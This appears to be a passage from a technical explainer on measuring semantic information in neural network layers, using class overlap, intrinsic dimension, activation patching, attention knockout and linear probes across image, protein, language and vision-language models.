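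The large version of Image GPT was trained without labels, yet its highest overlap is close to the 0.37 at the output of AlexNet, which was trained with them. According to the thesis, the overlap then drops to 0 by the end of the network. This fits the training task, because Image GPT is trained to predict the colour of the next pixel, and that colour may be quite different in two photographs of whippets. Valeriani and colleagues compare the model to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version.

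Photographs of one class can be close together without forming a separate group. The thesis found that in Image GPT the adjusted Rand index for the 300 classes was essentially zero at every layer, including the layer where the overlap was 0.35. However, most groups of 100 to 3,000 photographs consisted almost entirely of animals or almost entirely of objects.

ESM-2, a family of protein models, learns by predicting hidden amino acids. Valeriani and colleagues tested it on 10,256 proteins, with superfamilies as the labels and k = 10. The overlap was close to zero at the start of the network, about 0.8 through the middle layers and 0.4 in the last layer. These values cannot be compared directly with Image GPT's 0.35, because the labels, class sizes and k all differ.

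This result is useful in practice because biologists look for a protein's distant relatives among its nearest neighbours, and earlier work had used the last layer for this. In a separate test with k = 1, Valeriani and colleagues found that using a middle layer improved search accuracy by about 6%. This gain is much smaller than one might expect from the difference between 0.4 and 0.8. One likely reason is that a search with k = 1 succeeds if the closest protein is a relative, even if most of the next nine are not.

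The neighbour lists in ESM-2 change at different depths from those in ResNet152. In the first 40% of the network, each layer replaces about half of a protein's neighbours. In the middle layers of the larger models, more than 90% of the neighbours stay the same from one layer to the next, and in the last layers they change again.

### Intrinsic dimension and the search for the best layer

Measuring class overlap requires labels, which may be scarce. Valeriani and colleagues proposed using intrinsic dimension to find the layer richest in class information without labels. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the data without losing much information. For example, if a camera moves along a rail past a sleeping dog, its pictures differ in thousands of pixels, but the camera's position is enough to tell them apart. That position is a single number, so the intrinsic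 dimension of the pictures is 1.

Valeriani and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each point and its first and second nearest neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. When d is large, even a slightly larger distance takes in many more points, so the second neighbour is usually hardly further away than the first. If the points are spread evenly around each point, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value x is

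P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

In two dimensions, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour at least 41% further away than the nearest. In 20 dimensions, half have one at least 3.5% further away. The researcher measures the ratio of the two distances for every point and chooses the dimension d that best fits those ratios.

Valeriani and colleagues concluded that the layers richest in class information are at a local minimum in intrinsic dimension after its first peak. In the three versions of Image GPT, the intrinsic dimension rises to between 25 and 32 in the early layers, then falls to about 22 at 30–40% of the network's depth, close to where class overlap is highest. In the medium and large versions, it then rises to a second, lower peak. In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension peaks at between 20 and 32, then falls to between 5 and 7 in the middle layers, where the overlap is about 0.8.

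In ESM-2, the rule identifies a region rather than a single layer, because the low values extend over more than half of the layers. The small Image GPT lacks the second peak that makes the minimum easy to see in the other two. Doimo and colleagues also found in 2020 that, in a ResNet152 trained on handwritten digits, the intrinsic dimension was almost constant across layers and unrelated to class overlap. The same was true for a version of the dataset with shrunken, shifted digits, where the overlap starts low and has to rise.

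Valeriani and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on the language model Llama-2-70B, using sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, labelled by sentiment. The intrinsic dimension had three peaks and two local minima, and class overlap was highest at the first minimum, about 30% of the way through the network. They count this as support for the rule, but they needed the labels to tell which of the two minima was better. They also tested only one dataset with one kind of label, so it is unclear whether overlap with topic labels would be highest at the same depth.

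*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) linked abstraction to high intrinsic dimension instead. Across five language models and three datasets, it found a high-dimensional phase in which the hidden states first captured a full linguistic abstraction of the input and first became useful for other tasks. The earlier this phase began, the better the model was at language modelling. The two findings are compatible if abstract content first appears where dimension peaks and inputs with the same label move closer together as dimension falls. But someone choosing a layer from intrinsic dimension alone would pick a different one depending on which finding they followed.

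### Question subjects and answer letters

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared the same hidden states with two sets of labels. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and labelled each question by its subject, such as philosophy, and by its answer letter, from A to D. In six models of the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, they took the hidden state of the last prompt token, from which the model produces its answer. They searched each layer for dense groups of these hidden states and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the groups matched each set of labels, so their scores are not class overlaps.

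The models answered under three conditions: with the question alone, with up to five solved examples before it, and with the question alone after fine-tuning, which is further training on such questions. With five examples, the index for subjects reached 0.82 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at layer 3 or 4 of 32. In 75 of the 77 groups at its best layer, more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. Related subjects, such as medicine and biology or physics and chemistry, also lay near each other. With the question alone, the index stayed below 0.27.

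Part of this increase may come from shared text. MMLU provides only five examples per subject for use in prompts. If all five come from the question's own subject, as is usual for this test, any two philosophy questions follow the same examples and share most of their prompt. Their hidden states could then be close even if they did not encode the subject. Doimo, Serra and colleagues found a similar value, above 0.8, on a second collection of about 6,700 questions, but they used solved examples there too, so that result doesn't rule out this explanation.

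Questions group by answer letter in the second half of the network, mainly after fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the index for letters rises to about 0.25 near the middle, and between layers 20 and 30 most questions fall into a few large groups, each dominated by one letter. With five examples and no fine-tuning, the index stays below 0.05. Fine-tuning also changes the neighbour lists most in these later layers. The share of a question's neighbours that stay the same after fine-tuning falls from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17.

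Yet Llama 3 8B answers about 65% of the questions correctly in both cases, so it can evidently choose the right letter without arranging the questions in dense groups by letter. Doimo, Serra and colleagues explain that a boundary can separate the letters correctly even when many questions lie close to it, leaving no gap between the groups. In the more accurate Llama 3 70B, the index for letters reaches 0.35 to 0.40 with examples and about 0.45 after fine-tuning, so the difference nearly disappears.

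These results also conflict with a general rule that the best layer lies at a minimum of intrinsic dimension. In Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension rises from 2.5 near the input to a peak around layer 16. With five examples, the questions are best grouped by subject at layer 3 or 4, while the dimension is still rising. After the peak, the questions form only 10 to 20 groups, too few to match the 57 subjects.

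### Does the highest overlap mark the most semantic layer?

Valeriani and colleagues describe the layers with the highest class overlap as the most semantically rich. One argument for this reading is that inputs sharing an abstract label, such as "whippet" or a protein superfamily, can look very different on the surface. A layer that places them together must respond to something beyond pixel positions or exact amino acid sequences.

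But the conclusion depends on the labels. Suppose we labelled the photographs in the ResNet152 study "light" or "dark". The raw pixels already roughly separate these groups, and by layer 34 a photograph has almost none of its original neighbours, so the overlap with these labels would probably be highest at the input. We wouldn't call the input the most semantic layer, because we don't count brightness as meaning. We judge what counts as semantic when we choose the labels, and measuring the overlap doesn't test that judgement.

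Both sets of MMLU labels are reasonable candidates for meaning, since the subject is what a question is about and the letter is the answer the model has to work out. Unlike breeds and animals, the two sets are not nested, because every subject has questions with each of the four answers. If a layer grouped the questions perfectly by subject but mixed the letters at random, the overlap would be 1 for subjects and about 0.25 for letters, the chance level. The overlap could be high for both only if the layer also divided each subject by letter.

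The best layer may even differ between the words of a single text. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) treated each word in a document as a point and followed its neighbours across the layers of four language models. They used information imbalance, which measures how well the order of a point's neighbours at one layer predicts their order at another. They found that the intrinsic dimension of function words, such as "the", "she" and "of", rises and falls earlier than that of content words, such as nouns and verbs. In Gemma-2-2B, function words peak at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peak later.

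A simple classifier using only these changes could tell function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% when Vallisa and colleagues shuffled the measurements. The result combines measurements from all four models, and all the texts were in English.

In ModernBERT and BigBird, where each word can take in information from the words on both sides, function words largely keep the neighbours they had near the input. In Gemma and Llama, which use only earlier words, the neighbours of function words change most in the middle layers. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that the neighbours of "the" can't change until the model has processed the noun after it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in these two models the hidden state of "the" never depends on a later word. Its neighbours could still change because the hidden states of nouns change, or because its own hidden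 state increasingly reflects a prediction of the next word.

Valeriani and colleagues averaged hidden states over amino acids and pixels. Doing the same over all words combines such changes into one curve. The curve peaks at the layer where whole inputs are best grouped by the chosen labels, but individual words may change neighbours well before or after that layer.

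## Which tokens carry the class of an image in a vision-language model?

Averaging over tokens also hides which tokens carry the class of an image. Serra and colleagues measured class overlap at separate token positions. In models trained from scratch on images and text, the overlap was highest at the end-of-image token, which follows the image tokens. They call this token a "narrow gate" between image and text.

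### Class overlap by token position

The study covers seven models. Emu3 and two sizes of Meta's Chameleon were trained on images and text together from the start. The other four each combine an image encoder with a pretrained language model. LLaVA and Pixtral produce only text, while Janus and VILA-U also produce images. Emu3's developers had released separate versions for making images and for understanding them, so Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the image-making version on almost 190,000 samples of questions, captions and instructions to get one model that could do both.

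They took 100 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet animal classes and put the prompt "This animal is a" after each photograph. They then computed class overlap at selected token positions in every layer, with k = 30. The chance level is about 0.01.

In Chameleon-7B, the class overlap of the end-of-image token is near 0 in the first five layers and stays above 0.4 from layer 9 to the end of the network. The overlap of the image tokens peaks at about 0.2 in layer 8 and stays below 0.1 from layer 15 on. The other two models trained from scratch are similar. In Chameleon-34B, the end-of-image token exceeds 0.4 after layer 16 of 48, while the image tokens stay below 0.25. In Emu3, the end-of-image token exceeds 0.3 after layer 10 of 32, while the image tokens stay below 0.05.

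The end-of-image token enters the network as the same vector for every photograph, so any information at this position that distinguishes a whippet from a husky must have arrived through attention. In Chameleon-7B, most of it arrives between layers 5 and 9.

The fall in overlap at the image tokens resembles the one in Image GPT, where class overlap drops to 0 by the end of the network. Like Image GPT, Chameleon learns to predict the next image token, so its later layers may replace information about the animal with a prediction of the next patch of fur or pavement. The model doesn't have to predict an image token at the end-of-image token, because text comes after it.

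In LLaVA, the pattern is reversed. The overlap for the image tokens stays above 0.4 at every layer, while the overlap for the end-of-image token starts at about 0.2 and later falls below 0.1. The image tokens also have the highest overlap in Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, although in Janus the end-of-image token has a high overlap too.

Serra and colleagues repeated the measurement on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, using human-written captions instead of class labels. A separate language model, Qwen2-7B-GTE, turned each caption into a vector. They then counted how many of a photograph's nearest neighbours at a token position were also its nearest neighbours by caption vector. The curves closely resemble those for ImageNet, so the difference between the models does not depend on animal photographs or on having one label per image. Captions can also mention things that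 a class label leaves out, but the similar curves don't show which of these a token holds.

### What an image token can contain

A low class overlap at an image token is hard to interpret, partly because these models process the sequence from left to right. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, write the rule as a table M, with one row and one column for each position in the sequence:

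M[p, q] = 0 if q ≤ p, and −∞ otherwise

The model adds M to its attention scores before it converts them into weights. This gives every position after p a score of −∞, which becomes a weight of zero.

If 1,024 image tokens cover a photograph row by row, in 32 rows of 32, the 32nd token has access only to the top strip. If that strip shows sky and a whippet stands below it, nothing in the token's hidden state can come from the whippet, however many layers the network has. In Chameleon-7B, the class overlap of the 32nd token is near 0 at every layer, as we would expect from its position alone.

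The class overlap of the last image token in Chameleon-7B is also near 0 throughout. Position can't explain this result, because the last image token can take in information from the entire picture.

The left-to-right rule matters much less in LLaVA, because a separate encoder, SigLIP, processes the photograph before the language model receives it, so even the first image token can contain information about a whippet at the bottom of the picture. Serra and colleagues attribute LLaVA's high overlap at the start of the language model to this encoder. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, report something similar in PaliGemma-3B, which also has a separate encoder. When the image tokens enter its language model, the nearest neighbours of an image patch already show related parts of the picture. However, they picked the patch by hand, so this is an illustration more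 than a measurement.

What a fixed position shows also varies between photographs. Token 500 may cover a whippet's head in one picture and the sky in another. Suppose that, in each of the 100 classes, this token shows the animal in 40 photographs and background in 60. Suppose also that the hidden states showing animals group perfectly by class, while those showing background mix at random. The 40 photographs then have only same-class neighbours and the 60 have almost none, so the class overlap at this position is about 0.41 and cannot go higher, even though the token identifies the class perfectly whenever it shows an animal.

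How much this affects the published curves depends on what Serra and colleagues averaged. They write that they average across positions when they consider several tokens. If they computed an overlap for each position and then averaged the overlaps, the limit in the example applies. If they averaged the hidden states first, the limit does not apply, but the background would dilute the signal from the animal.

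The end-of-image token comes after the whole picture and has the same role in every photograph, which gives it an advantage over image tokens in any comparison of class overlap. A fairer comparison would use boxes drawn around the animals to select the image tokens that cover them. The result might be different, since Serra and colleagues cite work by Neo and colleagues which found that information about an object often lies in the tokens at the object's position.

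### Swapping one end-of-image token for another

Serra and colleagues applied activation patching to test whether the models use the end-of-image token. They paired up 20 animal classes, each with 100 photographs, matching king penguin with kit fox, for example, and proboscis monkey with Siberian husky. While a model processed a photograph of a penguin, they replaced the hidden state of the end-of-image token at one layer with the one from a photograph of a fox, but left the penguin's image tokens in place. The model then completed the sentence "This animal is a". Chameleon-34B refused to complete it, so they added an instruction to answer in a single word, number or short phrase.

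They compared the probabilities that the patched model gave to each possible next token with those from an ordinary run on the fox photograph:

similarity = Σᵢ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here, pᵢ is the probability of token i in the ordinary run and qᵢ is its probability in the patched run. Suppose the ordinary run gives "fox" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, while the patched run gives "fox" 0.6, "dog" 0.1 and "penguin" 0.3. The similarity is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.7. Scores range from 0, when no token has a nonzero probability in both runs, to 1, when the predictions are identical.

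The similarity peaks at 0.86 in both Chameleon models and 0.70 in Emu3. At the layer where it works best, the replacement makes the fox more probable than the penguin in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. In LLaVA, the original animal always remains more probable.

The effect of patching also depends on the layer, consistent with the overlap curves. Patching does almost nothing in the earliest layers, before information about the animal has reached the end-of-image token, and works best after about the first 30% of the layers. In Chameleon, the effect fades quickly after 70%, probably because the text tokens have already received that information. In Emu3, it fades more gradually.

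These results are much stronger evidence than class overlap that the model uses the information in a hidden state, because changing a single hidden state changes the answer. But a penguin and a fox are easy to tell apart, and the results don't show whether swapping the end-of-image token's hidden state could also change the answer from whippet to Italian greyhound. The prompt also asks only for the animal's name, so it's unclear whether the token determines how many dogs the model reports. One could test this by swapping the token's hidden state between photographs of one whippet and three whippets and asking for the number.

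### Blocking attention from the text

Serra and colleagues also used attention knockout to cut the connections between image and text. They stopped the text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token in one condition and to the image tokens in the other. In the second condition, the text tokens could still attend to the end-of-image token, which had access to the whole image.

They ran each model on 2,000 samples per dataset. VQAv2 contains short-answer questions about photographs, and MS-COCO and Flickr30k test whether a model's captions match those written by people. For ImageNet, they measured class overlap at the network's output, on the last token of "This animal is a".

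| Model | Text cannot take in information from | VQAv2 | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | (no change) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| | Last image token only | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Chameleon-34B | (no change) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
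| | Image tokens | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | (no change) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA | (no change) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Pixtral | (no change) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
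| | End-of-image token | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| | Image tokens | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Janus | (no change) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| VILA-U | (no change) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| | Image tokens | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

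When the text has no access to the end-of-image token, the two Chameleon models can hardly caption images, and the overlap with the animal classes falls to almost nothing. The four models built on existing language models lose very little in the same condition, but their captions fail completely when the text has no access to the image tokens.

When the text in Chameleon-7B can access the end-of-image token but not the image tokens, class overlap is 0.47, compared with 0.46 in the unchanged model. Class overlap therefore shows no loss, but the model does worse on every other test. Its score falls from 0.51 to 0.40 on VQAv2, from 0.48 to 0.27 on MS-COCO and from 0.34 to 0.17 on Flickr30k.

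This contrast comes from comparing the columns of Serra and colleagues' results, and they do not draw it themselves. One explanation is that the end-of-image token holds enough information to name the animal but lacks other information needed for questions and captions. Overlap with the class labels could not reveal such a loss, because the labels record only the animal. The scores are not broken down by type of question, so they do not show whether the model lost information about the number of dogs, their positions, the text on a sign, or something else.

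The last image token complicates this explanation. Blocking it alone lowers the VQAv2 score to 0.42, the MS-COCO score to 0.32 and the Flickr30k score to 0.20, which is most of the drop caused by blocking all 1,024 image tokens. Blocking ten random image tokens leaves the VQAv2 score at 0.51. Serra and colleagues write that no special token except the end-of-image token plays a significant role, but that is hard to reconcile with the fall in the MS-COCO captioning score from 0.48 to 0.32.

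The last image token could hold details about the whole picture that have little to do with the image's class, which would fit both its near-zero overlap and the drop in scores. But in the later layers of Chameleon-7B, this token receives between 66% and 86% of the attention from the text to the image. Removing that much attention could lower the scores by disturbing the model's calculations, whatever the token contains.

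Blocking the 32nd image token leaves the scores practically unchanged, even though that token receives more than 60% of this attention between layers 8 and 11. So removing a token that receives a lot of attention does not always lower the scores. This is only a partial check, because the 32nd token dominates for just a few layers. Replacing the last image token's hidden state with its average over many photographs could settle the matter, because it would remove what is specific to one picture while leaving a normal-looking vector in place.

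Class overlap does not predict the effect of blocking a token in Janus either. The end-of-image token has a high overlap, but blocking it changes no score by more than 0.01. The token's hidden states are arranged by class, but class information can evidently reach the text tokens from elsewhere.

In Emu3, blocking the text's access to the end-of-image token lowers the class overlap at the last prompt token from 0.35 to 0.24. The remaining information about the animal must have come from tokens before the end-of-image token, yet their own overlap never exceeds 0.05. Image tokens can therefore supply the class even when their hidden states are not grouped by class. This makes sense if the animal appears at different positions in different photographs, because attention can pick out the relevant tokens in each picture, while class overlap compares the same position in all of them.

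When Emu3 answers questions, the image tokens also matter more than the end-of-image token, the supposed gate. Blocking the image tokens lowers the VQAv2 score to 0.42, while blocking the end-of-image token lowers it only to 0.48. Serra and colleagues mention this exception but still conclude that communication in Emu3 flows mainly through the end-of-image token. Their conclusion fits Emu3's captions, whose scores fall by about half without this token, but not its answers to questions.

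Some of the lowest scores probably reflect damage from the knockout as well as missing information. A model without access to the image should still get some VQAv2 questions right by guessing, since the answer is often "yes" or "no". Pixtral and VILA-U score 0.37 and 0.39 without access to the image tokens, but LLaVA and Janus score 0.00. The knockout may have made these two models' output unusable for reasons other than the loss of the image.

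Serra and colleagues suggest that a model with a narrow gate could discard its image tokens once the end-of-image token contains their information, which would save memory and computation. Chameleon-34B could do this with almost no loss in captioning, but its VQAv2 score falls from 0.59 to 0.50. Class overlap falls only from 0.43 to 0.42, so checking it alone would underestimate the loss in performance.

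### Which models have a narrow gate?

Janus and VILA-U produce images but have no narrow gate. The first version of the study linked the gate to producing both images and text. The version that Serra and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 links it instead to "native" multimodal models, which are trained from scratch on images and text.

The hidden states of image and text tokens are also further apart in the native models than in LLaVA. In Chameleon, their cosine similarity stays below 0.1 at every layer, so they are nearly at right angles, while in LLaVA it rises from 0.2 to 0.5. When Serra and colleagues searched for dense groups of hidden states, every group in Chameleon and Emu3 came from only image tokens or only text tokens, whereas groups in LLaVA's late layers included both.

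Chameleon and Emu3 were both trained from scratch, but they also both represent an image with codes designed for reconstructing it, while LLaVA, Janus and VILA-U use encoders that had already learned to match images with text. Serra and colleagues suggest that such an encoder, together with a language model already trained on text, may be enough to prevent a narrow gate. Separating the two factors would require a model trained from scratch with a text-aligned encoder, or a pretrained language model that receives reconstruction codes. The evidence for the gate comes from three models in two families, both from 2024.

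### Routes through the question

The knockouts treat all the text after the image as one block. Later studies of models with separate image encoders divide that text further, and their results differ on which text tokens receive the image information first.

Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, a large model that produces only text, to "describe the image" for 80 photographs. They compared the model's usual description of each photograph with the one it gave under a knockout. A second language model listed the objects in both descriptions, and an F1 score measured how well the lists agreed, with 1 for a perfect match. Even knockouts with hardly any effect scored only about 0.8, because the second model did not always match the objects correctly.

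When the answer had no access to the image tokens but the request did, the F1 score was 0.4. The model could still name prominent objects and describe simple spatial relations, so the words "describe the image" must have carried a rough summary of the picture. When the answer had access to the image but the request did not, the score was 0. The model no longer gave meaningful responses in this case, so the score, like LLaVA's zeros, could partly be due to a breakdown of the output.

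Finer details came more directly from the image tokens. When InternVL2-76B produced a word for an object, the model attended most to the image tokens at the object's location. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) finds that blocking the text from image tokens that receive little attention has little effect, while blocking it from those that receive a lot lowers performance considerably. Performance falls less on questions about medium and large objects, which suggests that information about small objects depends on fewer tokens.

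*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) blocks text tokens one at a time and finds that image information goes mainly to the final token and to role tokens (which mark whether the user or the model is speaking), rather than to the question's words. According to the paper, these tokens first take in the meaning of the question and then the parts of the image relevant to the question. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Cross-Modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, find that a combined representation of image and text moves to the last position in the higher layers.

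Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name an object, to give an object's position relative to another, and to give an object's position in the picture. They ran the model on two images with the same question but different answers, then replaced the hidden states of all the question's tokens, at every layer, with those from the run on the other image. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question's tokens supported the other, so the model's reply showed which tokens it relied on.

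| Task | Replies that followed the image tokens, drawn shapes | Replies that followed the image tokens, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 100% | 96.7% |
| Position relative to another object | 2% | 8.6% |
| Position in the picture | 100% | 10.1% |

The model therefore took an object's identity directly from the image tokens, but information about relative position had already passed into the question's tokens. Information about an object's position in the picture took a different route in simple drawings than in photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a crowded photograph the model may first have to find the object.

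When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question's tokens also began to carry the object's identity, although accuracy hardly changed. A map of which tokens carry an image's class is therefore specific to the prompt, and it does not show where the model stores an object's location. These experiments left out special tokens, so they cannot show whether the end-of-image token has any role in Qwen3-VL.

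Salazar and colleagues also found that when a knockout blocked the direct route from the image tokens to the final token, the information could reach the final token through the question instead, and the model still answered correctly. A knockout can therefore show that a model is able to use a route without showing that it normally uses it.

The same could be true of Chameleon-34B, whose MS-COCO score falls only from 0.47 to 0.46 when the text has no access to the image tokens. The model may never use them directly for captions, or it may normally use them and fall back on the end-of-image token when they are unavailable. To help distinguish these possibilities, one could swap the image tokens' hidden states between two photographs while leaving the end-of-image token and all attention connections in place.

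## How does class overlap differ from a linear probe?

Linear probes and class overlap both relate hidden states to labels, but only probes need training. On the same hidden states, either probe accuracy or class overlap can be perfect while the other is near chance.

### How researchers train and test a linear probe

To classify a photograph, a linear probe computes a score for each class c from the d numbers in the hidden state, and picks the class with the highest score:

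score(c) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Training fits weights w and a constant b for each class, while the network's own parameters stay frozen. With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and 100 classes, the probe has 409,600 weights.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 language models. They wanted to know whether the hidden state of a word such as "walked" reveals its lemma, the dictionary form "walk", and its inflection, here the past tense. They put the hidden states of the training words into a table X, with one row per word. A second table, Y, has a 1 in the column of each word's correct class and zeros elsewhere. Ridge regression then gives all the weights in one calculation:

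W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

These weights make the scores as close as possible to Y, subject to a penalty on large weights. The number λ sets the penalty's strength, and Li and Subramani chose 0.01. The matrix I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

For photographs, researchers more often adjust the probe's weights in many small steps, each of which makes the correct classes a little more probable. The result depends on the step size, so *Growing to See* (2026), a study of ways to train image encoders with less compute, trains seven probes at once with different step sizes and reports the best one.

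A probe's accuracy on its training examples means little, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant for each class, trained without a penalty, can usually fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, even random ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples left out of training. Li and Subramani trained on 70% of their words, chose settings on another 10% and tested on the remaining 20%.

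### Which changes to the hidden states matter

In the earlier example of a hidden state with two numbers, brightness and the number of dogs, a probe for the number of dogs can give brightness a weight of zero. Class overlap has no weights, so brightness counts in full in every distance.

The two measures therefore respond to different changes in the hidden states. The table assumes Euclidean distance and a probe trained without a penalty.

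| Change to the hidden states | Class overlap | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the same vector to all of them | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Rotating them all together | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Multiplying them all by the same number | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Can change | Stays the same |
| Moving a tight cluster as a whole, but not near another | Stays the same | Can change |

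Stretching doesn't affect the probe because new weights can cancel it out. If stretching multiplies the value for the number of dogs by 100, a weight 100 times smaller gives the same score. The same is true of any invertible linear map, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and skewing. If the map A turns each hidden state x into Ax, replacing the weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw leaves every score unchanged.

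Moving a whole cluster doesn't affect class overlap as long as the cluster has more than k members, because each member keeps its neighbours. A linear probe has to separate the classes with straight boundaries, so its accuracy depends on where the clusters lie.

In practice, stretching does affect probes somewhat. A penalty on large weights makes it harder for a probe to read a property that varies only slightly, because the probe needs large weights to read it. Training in small steps has a similar effect, since the weights on numbers that vary widely settle first. To reduce this problem, *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) standardises the hidden states before training the probe, by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising stretches some coordinates more than others, so it can also change the class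 overlap.

### A class hidden by irrelevant differences

Suppose the hidden state for each photograph of a cat or a dog has 101 numbers. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The other 100 describe things unrelated to the animal, such as the light and the background, and are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

For two random photographs, the difference along one irrelevant axis has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18, so each such axis adds 18 to the squared distance on average. All 100 together add an average of 1,800, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 2 × 18²), or about 255. If one photograph shows a cat and the other a dog, the first axis adds (1 − (−1))² = 4.

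An extra 4 barely changes which photographs are closest. With 5,000 cats, 5,000 dogs and k = 30, the class overlap is about 0.52, and chance is 0.5.

A probe that gives the first number a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0 classifies every photograph correctly. Least-squares training without a penalty finds these weights from 102 photographs, one for each of the 101 weights and one for the constant. With only 50 photographs, many other sets of weights would fit the training labels just as well, and most of them would rely partly on the light or the background.

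Standardising raises class overlap only a little, to about 0.65. It reduces the standard deviation of the irrelevant axes from 3 to 1, but there are still 100 of them and only one useful axis. Multiplying the first number by 50 would raise the overlap to 1, because that axis would then contribute 10,000 to the squared distance between a cat and a dog. But a researcher would have to know which axis to stretch, and training a probe is a way to find out.

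### A class that no straight line separates

A probe can also miss a label that class overlap detects perfectly. Suppose each photograph shows two dogs, and the hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is close to +1 if the left dog is a whippet and close to −1 if it is a husky. The second does the same for the right dog. The label is whether the dogs are the same breed.

The photographs form four tight clusters at the corners of a square. Photographs of two whippets are at (1, 1) and photographs of two huskies are at (−1, −1), so the "same breed" class occupies two opposite corners and the "different breeds" class occupies the other two. Each photograph's neighbours all come from its own cluster and so share its label, which makes class overlap 1.

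No straight line separates the two "same breed" corners from the two "different breeds" corners. The best line gets three of the four clusters right, for 75% accuracy, but training usually doesn't find even that line. If the clusters are the same size, the left dog is a whippet as often as a husky under either label, and so is the right dog. Neither number alone helps predict the label, so least-squares training sets both weights to zero and the probe does no better than chance.

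A probe that can multiply the two numbers would solve this task, because their product is +1 for the same breed and −1 for different breeds. Small neural networks can approximate this product, which is why some studies train a non-linear probe as well as a linear one.

This failure depends on the four clusters lying in one plane. If one cluster lay outside that plane, a flat boundary could separate the two labels. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide up to 4,097 cluster centres in any way, unless the centres lie in a space with fewer dimensions. The problem is therefore more likely with labels that depend on a combination of a few properties, like "same breed", than with labels like "whippet".

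### Nearest-neighbour and probe accuracy for the same encoders

Studies of image encoders rarely report class overlap, but many report the accuracy of both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear probe. Like class overlap, the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy depends on neighbours, but the two need not rise and fall together.

For Image GPT, the available linear-probe and class-overlap figures are not directly comparable. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen et al., 2020) reports linear-probe accuracies of 96.3% on the small images of CIFAR-10 and 69.0% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure comes from a version of the model that receives compressed image codes instead of pixels. The class overlap of 0.35 comes from a pixel version and is not an accuracy. Both methods find class information in the middle layers, and Valeriani and colleagues note that Chen et al. had already found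 it there with linear probes.

Closer comparisons exist for two other kinds of encoder. DINO and the related iBOT learn without labels by making the encoder's outputs similar for different crops of a photograph. A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing hidden patches of a photograph from the visible ones. Both kinds usually have a CLS token, an extra token that researchers use as a summary of the whole photograph.

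The table shows ImageNet accuracies for small (S), base (B) and large (L) Vision Transformers. The DINO and iBOT values come from *Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning* (2025). Fuller, Lowe and colleagues trained the other two encoders for 800 epochs and reported their accuracies in *Masked Swingers* (2026).

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Difference in points |
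|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, S | 74.5% | 77.0% | 2.5 |
| iBOT, S | 75.2% | 77.9% | 2.7 |
| DINO, B | 76.1% | 78.2% | 2.1 |
| iBOT, B | 77.1% | 79.5% | 2.4 |
| iBOT, L | 78.0% | 81.0% | 3.0 |
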